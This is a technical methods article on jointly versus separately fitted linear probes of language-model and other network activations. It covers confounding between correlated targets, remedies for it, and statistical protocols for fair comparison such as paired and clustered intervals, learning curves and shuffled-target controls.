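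Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* that separately fitted probes can overlap heavily. They studied Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (3 and 32 billion). The probes predicted the years of birth, death and career start for people, and the area, population, elevation, latitude and longitude for places. Each prompt asked for one fact, as in "In what year was X born?", and the probe used the activation at the last token.

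Takagi and colleagues fitted a separate partial least squares probe for each fact, using 1,000 examples per probe. They chose the layer and the number of components by how well the probe predicted that fact alone. They also tested each probe on the other facts, using 402 people and 777 places from Wikidata. When they applied the career-start probe to activations from questions about birth years, it ranked people by birth year more accurately than the birth-year probe did.

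Fitting separately doesn't prevent this kind of overlap, which appeared even though the fit for one fact never used the labels of another. Birth year and career start have a rank correlation of 0.98 in a larger Wikidata sample, so a probe can predict either one well without distinguishing them. Takagi and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't clearly separate the two facts. The fitting method may also have contributed, since partial least squares with few components mainly captures what the targets have in common, as the first table shows.

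The question also changes along with the fact, so a probe that decodes "the year that answers this question" would transfer from career starts to birth years without confusing the two. Takagi and colleagues also used prompts containing only the name. For the smaller Llama model, the average size of the correlation between a probe's predictions and a different fact was 0.25 with questions and 0.21 without. On average, then, the question explains only part of the overlap, although these figures cover all pairs of facts, not just years. In another experiment, they put up to eight example questions with numerical answers before the real one. The average of those irrelevant answers shifted the probes' predictions, which also suggests that the probes partly decode a general representation of magnitude.

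To separate the facts, they used partial correlation, which measures how strongly a prediction ŷ follows a fact y after controlling for another fact z:

r(ŷ, y | z) = (r(ŷ, y) − r(ŷ, z) r(y, z)) / √((1 − r(ŷ, z)²)(1 − r(y, z)²))

"Fidelity" is the partial correlation of a probe's predictions with its own fact, controlling for the other fact. "Contamination" is the partial correlation of those predictions with the other fact, controlling for the probe's own fact. The results for the smaller Llama model were as follows.

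| Probe | Other fact | Fidelity | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | Career start | Peaks above 0.3 | Below 0.2 |
| Career start | Birth year | Below 0.2 | Above 0.4 |
| Population | Area | Above 0.7 | Below 0.3 |
| Area | Population | Below 0.6 | Above 0.4 |

The pattern for the years was similar in the other models. Takagi and colleagues suggest that birth year and population dominate because language models encode widely mentioned facts more strongly, while less common facts get mixed up with related ones.

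Partial correlations are hard to interpret when two facts are this strongly correlated. After controlling for career start, only about 4% of the variance in birth year remains. If a birth-year probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with birth year and its errors were pure noise, its fidelity would be only 0.38 (treating rank correlations as ordinary ones). So a low fidelity does not show that a probe reads the wrong fact.

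Errors in the recorded facts can have the opposite effect. Suppose a "birth-year" probe reads the true career start perfectly, and the recorded career starts have a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones. Controlling for the recorded values removes too little, so the probe still gets a fidelity to birth year of 0.84. Takagi and colleagues point out that their method is also limited to controlling for one other fact at a time. Death year, for example, has a correlation of 0.96 with birth year and could also account for some of the predictions.

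### Joint models that lean on correlated labels

Computer vision met this problem before anyone probed language models. Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014), in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, noted that a classifier for "furry" may learn "brown" if most furry animals in the training images are brown. They sorted attributes into groups such as colour, texture and shape, and fitted all the classifiers with the penalty

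λ Σₖ Σ_g ‖B[k, g]‖

where B[k, g] holds the coefficients on input number k for the attributes in group g. Within a group, the penalty favours classifiers that use the same inputs. Jayaraman and colleagues say it also makes different groups compete for inputs.

The formula's loss and penalty both split by group, so for a fixed λ the labels for "brown" have no effect on a classifier for "furry" in another group. Any benefit must come from sharing within groups or from using fewer inputs. For example, a classifier for "brown" that has to use the same inputs as the classifiers for "red" and "yellow" is less likely to rely on texture.

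The method was tested on 422 attributes in three data sets, using hand-designed image features. The table gives the mean average precision, which is higher when images with the attribute rank above those without it.

| Data set | Test images | Separate classifiers | One group for all attributes | Several groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | New categories | 0.184 | 0.178 | 0.211 |
| Birds | Training categories | 0.237 | 0.222 | 0.265 |
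| Animals | New categories | 0.537 | 0.538 | 0.550 |
| Animals | Training categories | 0.669 | 0.602 | 0.648 |
| Objects | New categories | 0.273 | 0.260 | 0.299 |
| Objects | Training categories | 0.377 | 0.256 | 0.302 |

Grouping improved the results on new categories, where attributes occur in different combinations. For animals and objects, separate classifiers did better on the training categories, where relying on the usual combinations helps. Sharing across all attributes did worse than using separate classifiers in all but one comparison.

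Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, studied the problem in networks trained from scratch. They prove that when two yes-or-no labels are correlated, the best classifier for one also uses the evidence for the other. For example, suppose the labels agree 90% of the time and each has its own input number, with mean 1 for yes, mean −1 for no and variance 1. If the input for label A is 0, which is no evidence either way, and the input for label B is 2, the best classifier gives A an 89% probability of being yes.

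This proof concerns what is in the input and does not depend on joint training. Hu and colleagues argue that a network trained on one label can leave out the evidence for the other. A separate probe cannot remove that evidence, because the frozen activation contains the evidence for both labels. Their experiments with trained networks do show a difference. In one, each image had two handwritten digits side by side, and the test images used pairs of digits that never occurred in training.

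| Data | Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Share of sensitivity to irrelevant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Separate | 0.931 | 0.906 | 0.128 |
| Synthetic | Joint | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.246 |
| Two digits | Separate | 0.981 | 0.874 | 0.261 |
| Two digits | Joint | 0.987 | 0.846 | 0.328 |

Joint training fitted the training data slightly better and the test data worse. It also made the networks more sensitive to the other label's evidence, though the separate networks used that evidence too.

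Their remedy splits the shared layer into modules, penalises correlation between the modules' outputs and favours modules that are useful for a task in both the training and validation data. It improved results by an average of 5.5% over ordinary joint training on five data sets, compared with 3.5% for methods that adjust conflicting gradients. In the two-digit test, removing the correlation penalty lowered accuracy from 0.915 to 0.882. The penalty alone would have no effect on a rank-limited linear probe, because one can always make the r shared numbers uncorrelated without changing B.

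*ORCA* (2025) addresses recommendation systems in which predictions of how long a user will stay on an item rely too much on predictions of whether the user will click. It gives extra weight to cases where the click prediction is accurate and the time prediction is poor, on the assumption that the correlation between clicks and time has misled the model there. In some of those cases, though, the time may just be hard to predict. *CORE-MTL* (2026) analyses methods that coordinate tasks only through their gradients, and examines which properties of the shared layer stop these methods from generalising to new kinds of data.

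### When borrowing is legitimate

Borrowing from another target improves predictions if the correlation is as strong in use as in training. In the example with noisy activations, the probe with coefficients (0.53, 0.25) has an R² of 0.73 on correlated data, compared with 0.67 for the best probe that uses only the target's own direction. On balanced data, the borrowing probe's R² drops to 0.55, while the other probe's stays at 0.67. Between these two cases, the borrowing probe's R² rises linearly with the correlation, so it predicts better than the other probe when the correlation in use is above about 0.51.

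For translation scores, the risk is that translations start coming from a new source, such as a system that is fluent but often inaccurate. A probe that borrows from fluency to predict accuracy will overestimate the accuracy of these translations, which are the ones a quality score is most useful for detecting.

Negative correlations can help as much as positive ones. *Learnable Group Transform* (2025), a small study of rice traits, reports that moderately correlated traits gained from joint training. It suggests that another trait may have lost accuracy because its correlation with one of the others was −0.40. But in a linear joint fit, the sign makes no difference, since reversing the scale of one target turns a negative correlation into a positive one.

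### Remedies and what they cost

**Balancing the data** removes the correlation between targets before fitting. Suppose two yes-or-no targets are each true for half of the texts and have a correlation of 0.8. They agree on 90% of the texts, so a balanced subset can keep at most 20% of the data, or about 557 of the 2,783 training translations. Weighting the rarer combinations more heavily instead of discarding texts gives an effective sample size of 36% of the data. For normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5 or more, the weights needed for exact balance have infinite variance, so a few texts would dominate the fit.

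Some targets cannot be balanced. A career must start after birth, so a person's birth year and career start can vary independently only within a narrow range. *Omni-Attribute* (2025) raises a similar problem with a system for transferring attributes between images. The system tends to transfer a person's hairstyle along with their identity, and the paper raises the question of whether hairstyle is part of identity.

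**Counterfactual data** supplies the missing combinations. For example, one could rewrite an accurate, fluent translation so that it is inaccurate but still fluent. Language models can do much of this rewriting. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) has a model edit one sentence of a pair as little as possible so that its logical relation to the other changes. Someone still has to check that each edited example has the intended label and that nothing else that matters has changed.

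For probes on image models, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compares this remedy with removing the misleading direction from the activation. On the paper's scale of improvement, using counterfactual images scored 84.7 on an artificial task and 70.6 on recognising blond hair, while removing the direction scored 53.4 and 22.6. The paper attributes this gap to the model spreading the misleading concept over several redundant directions. Labelling whole clusters of counterfactuals instead of each image worked about as well on the artificial task, but lost about a third of the improvement on blond hair.

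**Residualised labels** remove the part of one target that another predicts. With a correlation of 0.8, the new label for target 2 is y₂ − 0.8y₁, which equals 0.6e. If the network doesn't encode target 2, the probe's R² falls to 0, as it should. If the network encodes both targets without noise, R² is 1, which correctly shows that the activation has information about target 2 beyond what target 1 provides.

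But the coefficients are then (−0.8, 1) instead of (0, 1), so steering along them would also lower target 1. To avoid this, one can also regress each activation on y₁ and fit the probe to the residuals of the activations and target 2. In the example with noisy activations, this gives (0, 0.42), which has the right direction. The method needs accurate labels for target 1, since any error in them leaves some of target 1 in the residuals. It also reduces the variance of target 2 to 36% of its original value at a correlation of 0.8 and to 4% at 0.98, where rating errors could easily account for most of the remaining variance.

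**Penalties against sharing** push the probes apart, which requires terms that multiply different targets' coefficients, such as (b₁ᵀb₂)². Zhou, Jin and Hoi proposed the exclusive lasso in 2010. For each input number, it sums the absolute coefficients across all targets and squares the result. This penalty suits inputs with separate meanings, such as colour and texture, better than activations in which each property is spread over many numbers.

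Using these penalties assumes that the targets should have different directions. If two targets use the same direction, forcing their probes to be perpendicular limits the average R² to 0.5. This limit holds when there is no noise and the activation numbers are uncorrelated with equal variance. *Domain Expansion* (2026) reports no such loss after assigning ten tasks to perpendicular axes, even though five of the tasks duplicated the other five. But it trained the whole network, which could learn a second copy of each duplicated task. A probe on frozen activations can use only the directions that are already there. The penalty also makes the cosines between probes small, so small cosines are not evidence that the network represents the targets in different directions.

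## How to test a joint probe against separate probes

A joint probe should be compared with the best separate probes that can be fitted to the same activations. Weak baselines have produced false gains in multi-task learning. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) retested algorithms that adjust how a network trains on several tasks at once. None did better than minimising a weighted sum of the task losses with well-chosen fixed weights, and gains reported in earlier papers often disappeared once this simpler method was properly tuned. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) found that even an unweighted sum matched or beat such algorithms when combined with standard regularisation. Both teams trained whole networks, but ridge probes also depend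 heavily on tuning.

### Fitting both kinds of probe on equal terms

1. Divide the texts into five folds and hold out each in turn as test data. Keep everything that comes from one source text in the same fold, as in the earlier studies, although this sometimes makes little difference. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) probes how a language model reacts to a disturbance in its reasoning, and ignoring the grouping by question changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. A text also has to be on the same side of the split for every target. If a translation's accuracy score is in the training data and its fluency score is in the test data, a joint probe can carry the rater's error from one to the other, which separate probes can't do.
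2. Compute means, standard deviations and any principal components from the training folds only, so that the test texts have no influence on the fit.
3. For the baseline, fit a ridge probe to each target and choose its λ by a second round of cross-validation inside the training folds. Each target needs its own λ because a shared one can handicap the baseline. Use a fine grid, and extend it if the best value is at either end. Xin and colleagues simulated searches over three learning rates, each ten times the last. Shifting the grid changed the best result by six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did.
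4. Fit the joint probe on the same folds, choosing its rank and λ together in the inner round. Include full rank and the separate probes themselves among the options, so that the procedure can reject sharing.
5. Let both methods try the same number of settings. With three ranks and eleven penalties, the joint probe has 33 combinations, so each separate probe should get 33 penalties.
6. Also fit a full-rank probe with one λ for all targets. Comparing it with the rank-limited probe isolates the effect of the rank, and comparing it with the baseline gives the cost of sharing λ.

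### The difference on each target

For one target and test text i, let

δᵢ = [(yᵢ − ŷᵢ(separate))² − (yᵢ − ŷᵢ(joint))²] / s²

where s² is the target's variance in the test texts. The average of δ is the joint probe's R² minus the separate probe's R². Both probes tend to make large errors on the same texts, so δ varies much less than the errors themselves. The standard error of its average is the standard deviation of δ divided by √m, where m is the number of test texts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula for comparing two language models on one set of questions.

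This formula assumes that the texts are independent, but translations of the same sentence are not. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for such data. These errors count each cluster as a single observation if its members are perfectly correlated, and need no adjustment if its members are uncorrelated.

Suppose the test data contain four translations of each of 150 sentences, and the joint probe's R² is 0.03 higher. Assume that each probe's squared errors, divided by s², have a standard deviation of 1, and that these scaled errors have a correlation of 0.95 between the probes. Assume also that δ has a correlation of 0.3 between translations of the same sentence.

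| Calculation | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|
| Treating the two probes' errors as independent | −0.083 to 0.143 |
| Paired | 0.005 to 0.055 |
| Paired and clustered | −0.005 to 0.065 |

Without pairing, the comparison is nearly useless, and without clustering, a doubtful gain looks established.

A bootstrap does both at once. It draws whole source texts with replacement, recomputes both values of R² on the drawn texts, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. With few source texts, any of these intervals may be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on the normal distribution when there are fewer than a few hundred items, and finds that they also fail for clustered questions. The intervals also treat the fitted probes as fixed, so repeating the whole procedure on several random splits would show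 how much the result depends on the training texts.

The results should include the difference and its interval for every target, the largest loss, and the share of targets that improve. A mean gain of 0.02 over ten targets could consist of nine gains of 0.05 and one loss of 0.25. But the largest loss is partly due to chance. If the two methods are equally good on all of 40 targets, and the errors in the differences are independent with a standard error of 0.013, the worst target will show a loss of about 0.028 on average. A loss of that size needs checking on new texts before anyone attributes it to the joint fit.

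### Two ways to average R²

By default, scikit-learn's R² function averages the R² values of several targets with equal weight, according to its manual page, *sklearn.metrics.r2 score*. The alternative weights each R² by the target's variance. This is the same as dividing the total squared error across targets by their total variation and subtracting the result from one, so targets measured in large units dominate.

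Suppose the standard deviation is 20 for accuracy scores and 10 for style scores. The variances are then 400 and 100, which gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Probe | R², accuracy | R², style | Uniform average | Variance-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.400 | 0.460 |
| Joint | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.375 | 0.468 |

The separate probes score better on the uniform average and the joint probe scores better on the weighted one, although both averages use the same predictions. Standardising the targets makes the two averages nearly equal, but the researcher is still choosing to weight the targets equally. Xin and colleagues found that the ranking of three training algorithms changed when they gave one language pair more weight in the average. If some targets matter more in use, the researcher should fix their weights before seeing the results.

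Small test folds can distort either average. If a rare yes-or-no label never occurs in a fold, R² is undefined there, but scikit-learn by default returns 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 otherwise. Computing R² once on the pooled held-out predictions from all folds usually avoids this.

### Getting each target right and getting all of them right

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, probe four language models for what a user's query requires. The three targets are whether the answer needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether the request would change something in the world, such as making a booking. They wrote 220 deceptive queries, each with wording that suggests the wrong label for one target. One is a question about how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists. The title suggests a live inventory, but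 the query itself contains the number.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper reports two accuracies on these queries. The first, 79.09% (174 queries), scores each query only on the target that its wording disguises, so it is not an average over all three targets. The second, 60.45% (133 queries), counts a query as correct only if all three labels are right. On the other 41 of the 174 queries, the probes got the disguised target right but at least one other label wrong.

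The two measures can also rank methods differently. For comparison, Choo and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on the text alone: one on words and word pairs, one on those features plus short strings of characters, and one on sentence embeddings. Adding the character strings raised the number of queries with the disguised target predicted correctly from 136 to 137, but lowered the number with all three labels correct from 85 to 79.

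Choo and colleagues fitted a separate logistic probe for each of three targets, using a different layer for each, and called the share of queries with all three labels correct "joint accuracy". On their main test set of 920 queries, the Llama probes have individual accuracies of 97.28%, 97.28% and 99.24%, and a joint accuracy of 94.02%. If their errors were independent, the joint accuracy would be 93.9%. High joint accuracy therefore doesn't require a joint fit. To test whether a joint fit would improve it, a researcher has to tune both kinds of probe for joint accuracy and compare their scores on it.

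### Learning curves

If joint fitting helps by reducing estimation error, its advantage should disappear as the training set grows. One can test this by keeping the test texts fixed, drawing random subsets of the training texts by source, and repeating all the tuning at each subset size. Each size needs several draws because small samples differ a lot.

The joint probe's advantage can grow at first as training texts are added. With very few texts, well-tuned probes of both kinds predict little more than the mean, so they perform almost the same. Suppose three targets have identical true coefficients, independent residuals and an ideal R² of 0.1, and the activations have 128 dimensions that are uncorrelated in the training texts. The earlier ridge formula then gives the following results.

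| Training texts | R², separate | R², joint | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.019 |
| 600 | 0.034 | 0.061 | 0.027 |
| 1,800 | 0.061 | 0.082 | 0.021 |
| 5,400 | 0.082 | 0.093 | 0.011 |

Each joint probe gives the same result as a separate probe fitted on three times as many texts, because all three sets of labels measure the same thing. The gain from joint fitting peaks at about 670 texts, so a study that stopped at 600 would show only the increase.

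If the gain instead levels off above zero at large n, the comparison is probably unfair. The baseline's penalty grid may be too narrow, or the joint probe may have a non-linear layer that the separate probes lack. If the gain turns negative, the joint fit is leaving out real signal.

Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal (2026), in *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves*, fit curves of this kind to data on whether each of 50,522 chemical compounds acts on each of 244 proteins. There are labels for 222,249 pairs, so about 98% are missing (the paper says 90%). They put compounds with the same core structure in the same fold, trained neural networks on one to nine of the ten folds, and described accuracy as

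A(n) = c − exp(b − an)

where c is the accuracy with unlimited data, and a and b determine how quickly the network approaches it. For joint training, they add the number of labels for all the other targets, m, as a second kind of sample size:

A(n, m) = c − exp(b − an − a′m)

The ratio a′/a is the number of a target's own labels that are as useful as one label for another target. In the example above, that ratio would be 1.

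With nine training folds, joint training gave nominally significant improvements in AUC for 137 targets (56%) and in the area under the precision-recall curve for 94 (39%), so the share of targets that benefit depends on the measure. Millinghoffer and colleagues also compared the curves of the separate and joint networks. Targets with larger gains in AUC tended to have larger increases in c (rank correlation 0.51), while changes in a were unrelated to the gains (−0.01). Taken at face value, these correlations mean that joint training raised the ceiling instead of helping the networks reach it with less data.

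That would not contradict the theory for linear probes, whose ceiling does not depend on other targets, because these networks learn their own hidden layer. But c is an extrapolation, and its value depends on the form of the curve. Suppose two methods both approach an R² of 0.5 and fall short of it by 0.3/n and 0.1/n, with n counted in folds. Exponential curves fitted to their results at one, five and nine folds level off at 0.47 and 0.49, which suggests a difference in ceilings that does not exist. In the study itself, a curve of the form c − a/log(n), which approaches its ceiling extremely slowly, fitted almost as well as the exponential, with a total squared error of 0.0234 compared with 0.0230. The data therefore provide little information about the ceiling.

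For ridge probes, a better form is R²(n) = cn/(n + h), where n is the number of training texts, c is the probe's ceiling, and h is the number of texts at which it reaches half that ceiling. This form is exact under the table's assumptions and a rough approximation elsewhere. Sharing should lower h without changing c.

### Shuffled targets, dropped targets and balanced data

A learning curve shows how much sharing helps, but not why. Three controls can narrow down the reasons. Shuffling targets or leaving some out requires tuning the probes again, while using a balanced test set only changes the data they are scored on.

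The shuffled-target control adds a copy of a real target with its labels in random order. The copy has the same distribution as the original but no relation to the activations, so adding it should not change how a good joint procedure fits the real targets. A block of correlated targets, all shuffled in the same order, tests a rank limit better than a single shuffled target does. In the earlier example, targets 1 and 2 share a direction and target 3 has its own, with d = 100 and n = 1,000. Ten shuffled targets with label correlations of 0.8 share a pattern with variance 8.2, a tenth of which (0.82) ends up in the fitted values. Target 3 contributes only 0.37, so a rank-2 fit loses target 3 and fits the noise instead. Retuning should raise the rank to 3 and restore target 3.

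A related check is to shuffle the labels of every target except one. If the joint probe still beats the separate probe on that target, the advantage can't come from information in the other labels.

Leaving out one target at a time and refitting the joint probe shows which targets help which. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) defines a task's influence as the change in test loss when that task is left out. For q probe targets, this takes q + 1 fits and produces a table of the change in R² on every remaining target after each omission. *Measuring Fine-Grained Relatedness in Multitask Learning via Data Attribution* (2025) applies the idea to single training examples, which could reveal a few mislabelled texts that cause most of the harm.

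Leaving out one target at a time can miss the benefit of targets that substitute for one another. Suppose three targets have the same coefficients and the joint fit averages their probes, which reduces the variance from v for a separate probe to v/3. Leaving out one of the other two targets raises the variance by v/6, to v/2. Leaving out both raises it by 2v/3, to v, which is twice the sum of the two separate effects. Zhang and colleagues show that linear summaries of task influence miss such interactions, and they propose a non-linear model to predict them without retraining large networks. Linear probes take little enough compute to refit on every non-empty subset of the targets, and seven targets have 127 such subsets.

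The third control is a balanced test set, which shows whether a probe relies on correlations between targets. For three yes-or-no targets, the set needs an equal number of examples for each of the eight combinations. The main test set of Choo and colleagues has 115 queries per combination.

| Control | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Add shuffled targets | The real targets keep their accuracy | The tuning copes with irrelevant targets |
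| Add shuffled targets | Some real targets get worse | The rank is too low or the shrinkage too strong, so isolated targets are at risk |
| Shuffle all targets but one | The joint fit keeps its advantage | The advantage comes from extra shrinkage or better tuning |
| Leave out target k | Target j gets worse | The labels for k were helping j |
| Leave out target k | Target j improves | Negative transfer from k to j |
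| Leave out target k | Target j stays the same | The labels for k don't matter to j, or another target replaces them |
| Balanced test set | The joint probe keeps its lead | It estimates the target's own direction better |
| Balanced test set | The joint probe loses its lead | It borrows more from correlated targets than the separate probe does |
| Balanced test set | Both probes get much worse | Both borrow, so neither direction is safe to interpret |

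### What to try first

The table below lists suggested starting points, each compared with separate ridge probes. It is based mostly on the algebra, since there are few direct tests on transformer activations. A separate probe needs a larger n when the network encodes the target less well. Under the assumptions of the ridge formula, it reaches 95% of its ideal R² at about n = 5d if the ideal is 0.8, and at about n = 76d if the ideal is 0.2.

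| Texts and dimensions | Targets | Labels | Purpose | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n far above d | Any number | Complete | Prediction | Separate ridge probes |
| n near or below d | Two to five, perhaps related | Complete | Prediction | Separate ridge probes, then shrinkage towards their average with a tuned κ |
| n near or below d | Dozens, probably sharing a few directions | Complete | Prediction | Reduced-rank ridge regression |
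| n near or below d | A related group and some isolated targets | Complete | Prediction | A joint probe for the group and separate ridge probes for the rest |
| n well above d | Strongly correlated residuals | Some targets have labels on only part of the texts | Prediction | Generalised least squares with the residual covariance |
| Any | Any number | Different texts for different targets | Prediction | Separate ridge probes, each using every text that has its label |
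| Any | Correlated labels | Complete | Interpretation | Separate probes on balanced or counterfactual data |
| n well above d | Nearly uncorrelated labels | Complete | Interpretation | Separate probes with a light penalty |
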